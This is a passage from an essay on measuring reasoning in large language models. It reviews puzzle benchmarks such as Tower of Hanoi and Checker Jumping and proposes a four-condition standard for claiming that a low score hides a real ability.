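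Some of these failures may not be failures of reasoning. Utsho and colleagues reject any answer that departs from the required format, and use "collapse" for any answer that is incomplete or that their program can't read. They also keep the token limit the same on harder puzzles. They define the collapse point as the level at which accuracy falls fastest, but even a gentle decline has such a point. In their worked example, they claim to measure 4 liters with a 3-liter and a 5-liter jug, but end with 2 liters in the smaller jug and 5 in the larger.

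Other results are more favorable. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeed on Blocks World problems. Pushkin and Abbé separated planning from execution by giving models the best strategy for Checker Jumping. They then asked for one move at a time, each in a new prompt that contained only the current position.

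o4-mini solved the puzzle with 11 checkers of each color, which takes 143 moves, in 14% of runs. Taking a vote on each move raised this to 76%. With 12 checkers of each color, the success rate with voting was only 16%, because the model kept making the same mistakes at a few hard positions. Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, has the model predict eight moves ahead when its votes disagree, and combines predictions that start from neighboring positions. LEAD raised the success rate from 16% to 56%. GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 checkers of each color, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs.

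Different positions were hard for different models, so the puzzle itself wasn't the only obstacle. The models could often correctly make a move that they got wrong when asked for that move alone. But Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy, so their results don't show that the models could have found it on their own.

The evidence therefore supports part of Apple's claim. The models of early 2025 did lose track in long solutions, and token limits don't explain why. But the evidence doesn't support a fundamental barrier, since with later models and better procedures, failures begin only in much longer solutions.

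### A standard for claiming hidden ability

Anyone who says that a low score hides an ability should first name the ability. They then need a change to the test that raises the score and meets four conditions:

- It removes a demand that isn't part of the ability.
- It doesn't supply the ability.
- It helps more than a matched control, such as the same number of extra attempts or tokens without the change.
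- The improvement carries over to new problems.

*Code execution* can test some abilities but not others. When a computer runs a model's program, the computer makes the moves, so the result can show that the model knows a method but not that it could make 255 moves by itself. The Comment's test is weak evidence even of knowing a method, because writing a program for Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise that a model could have memorized. A better test would start from a random legal arrangement of disks, which the usual program can't handle. It would also include a control in which the model reasons at equal length without code. The study in which GPT-4 used code on letter analogies lacked this control.

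If a token limit was cutting answers off, a higher score under a larger limit is evidence of hidden ability, because the extra tokens give the model no information about the problem. In the audit of automatic judges, raising the limit increased pass@64 from 40.0% to 96.7%. Extra attempts can't explain the rise, because the model had 64 attempts either way. The gains should come mainly from problems with unfinished answers, and should recur on new problems. The token limit doesn't explain the failures on Apple's eight-disk puzzles, because the models had plenty of tokens left.

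*Repeated sampling* does not by itself show that a low score hides ability. It leaves the task's unrelated demands in place, and a model that succeeds once in 64 attempts may just be unreliable at the skill being tested. As with any pass@k score, the model also might not be able to tell which attempt succeeded. One success is stronger evidence when luck is implausible. For example, a long proof that Lean accepts shows that the model can sometimes produce such a proof. A second batch of samples would show how often it does so, and testing it on new theorems would show whether the ability extends beyond that one.

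*Partial credit* is evidence of an ability only if the credited steps require that ability. Apple's count of moves before the first error isn't evidence of planning, because the simulator checks only whether each move is legal, not whether it helps. In Tower of Hanoi, the smallest disk can always move, so a model could move it back and forth between two pegs forever without an error. A better measure would be the number of moves remaining to the goal, compared with the result for a player that makes random legal moves. Credit for steps that someone else chose, as in OracleLadder, isn't evidence of planning either.

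The evidence of ability is stronger for the model that reduced 36/84 to 3/8, because it chose and carried out the credited steps itself. To meet the last condition, it would still have to reduce several new fractions correctly.
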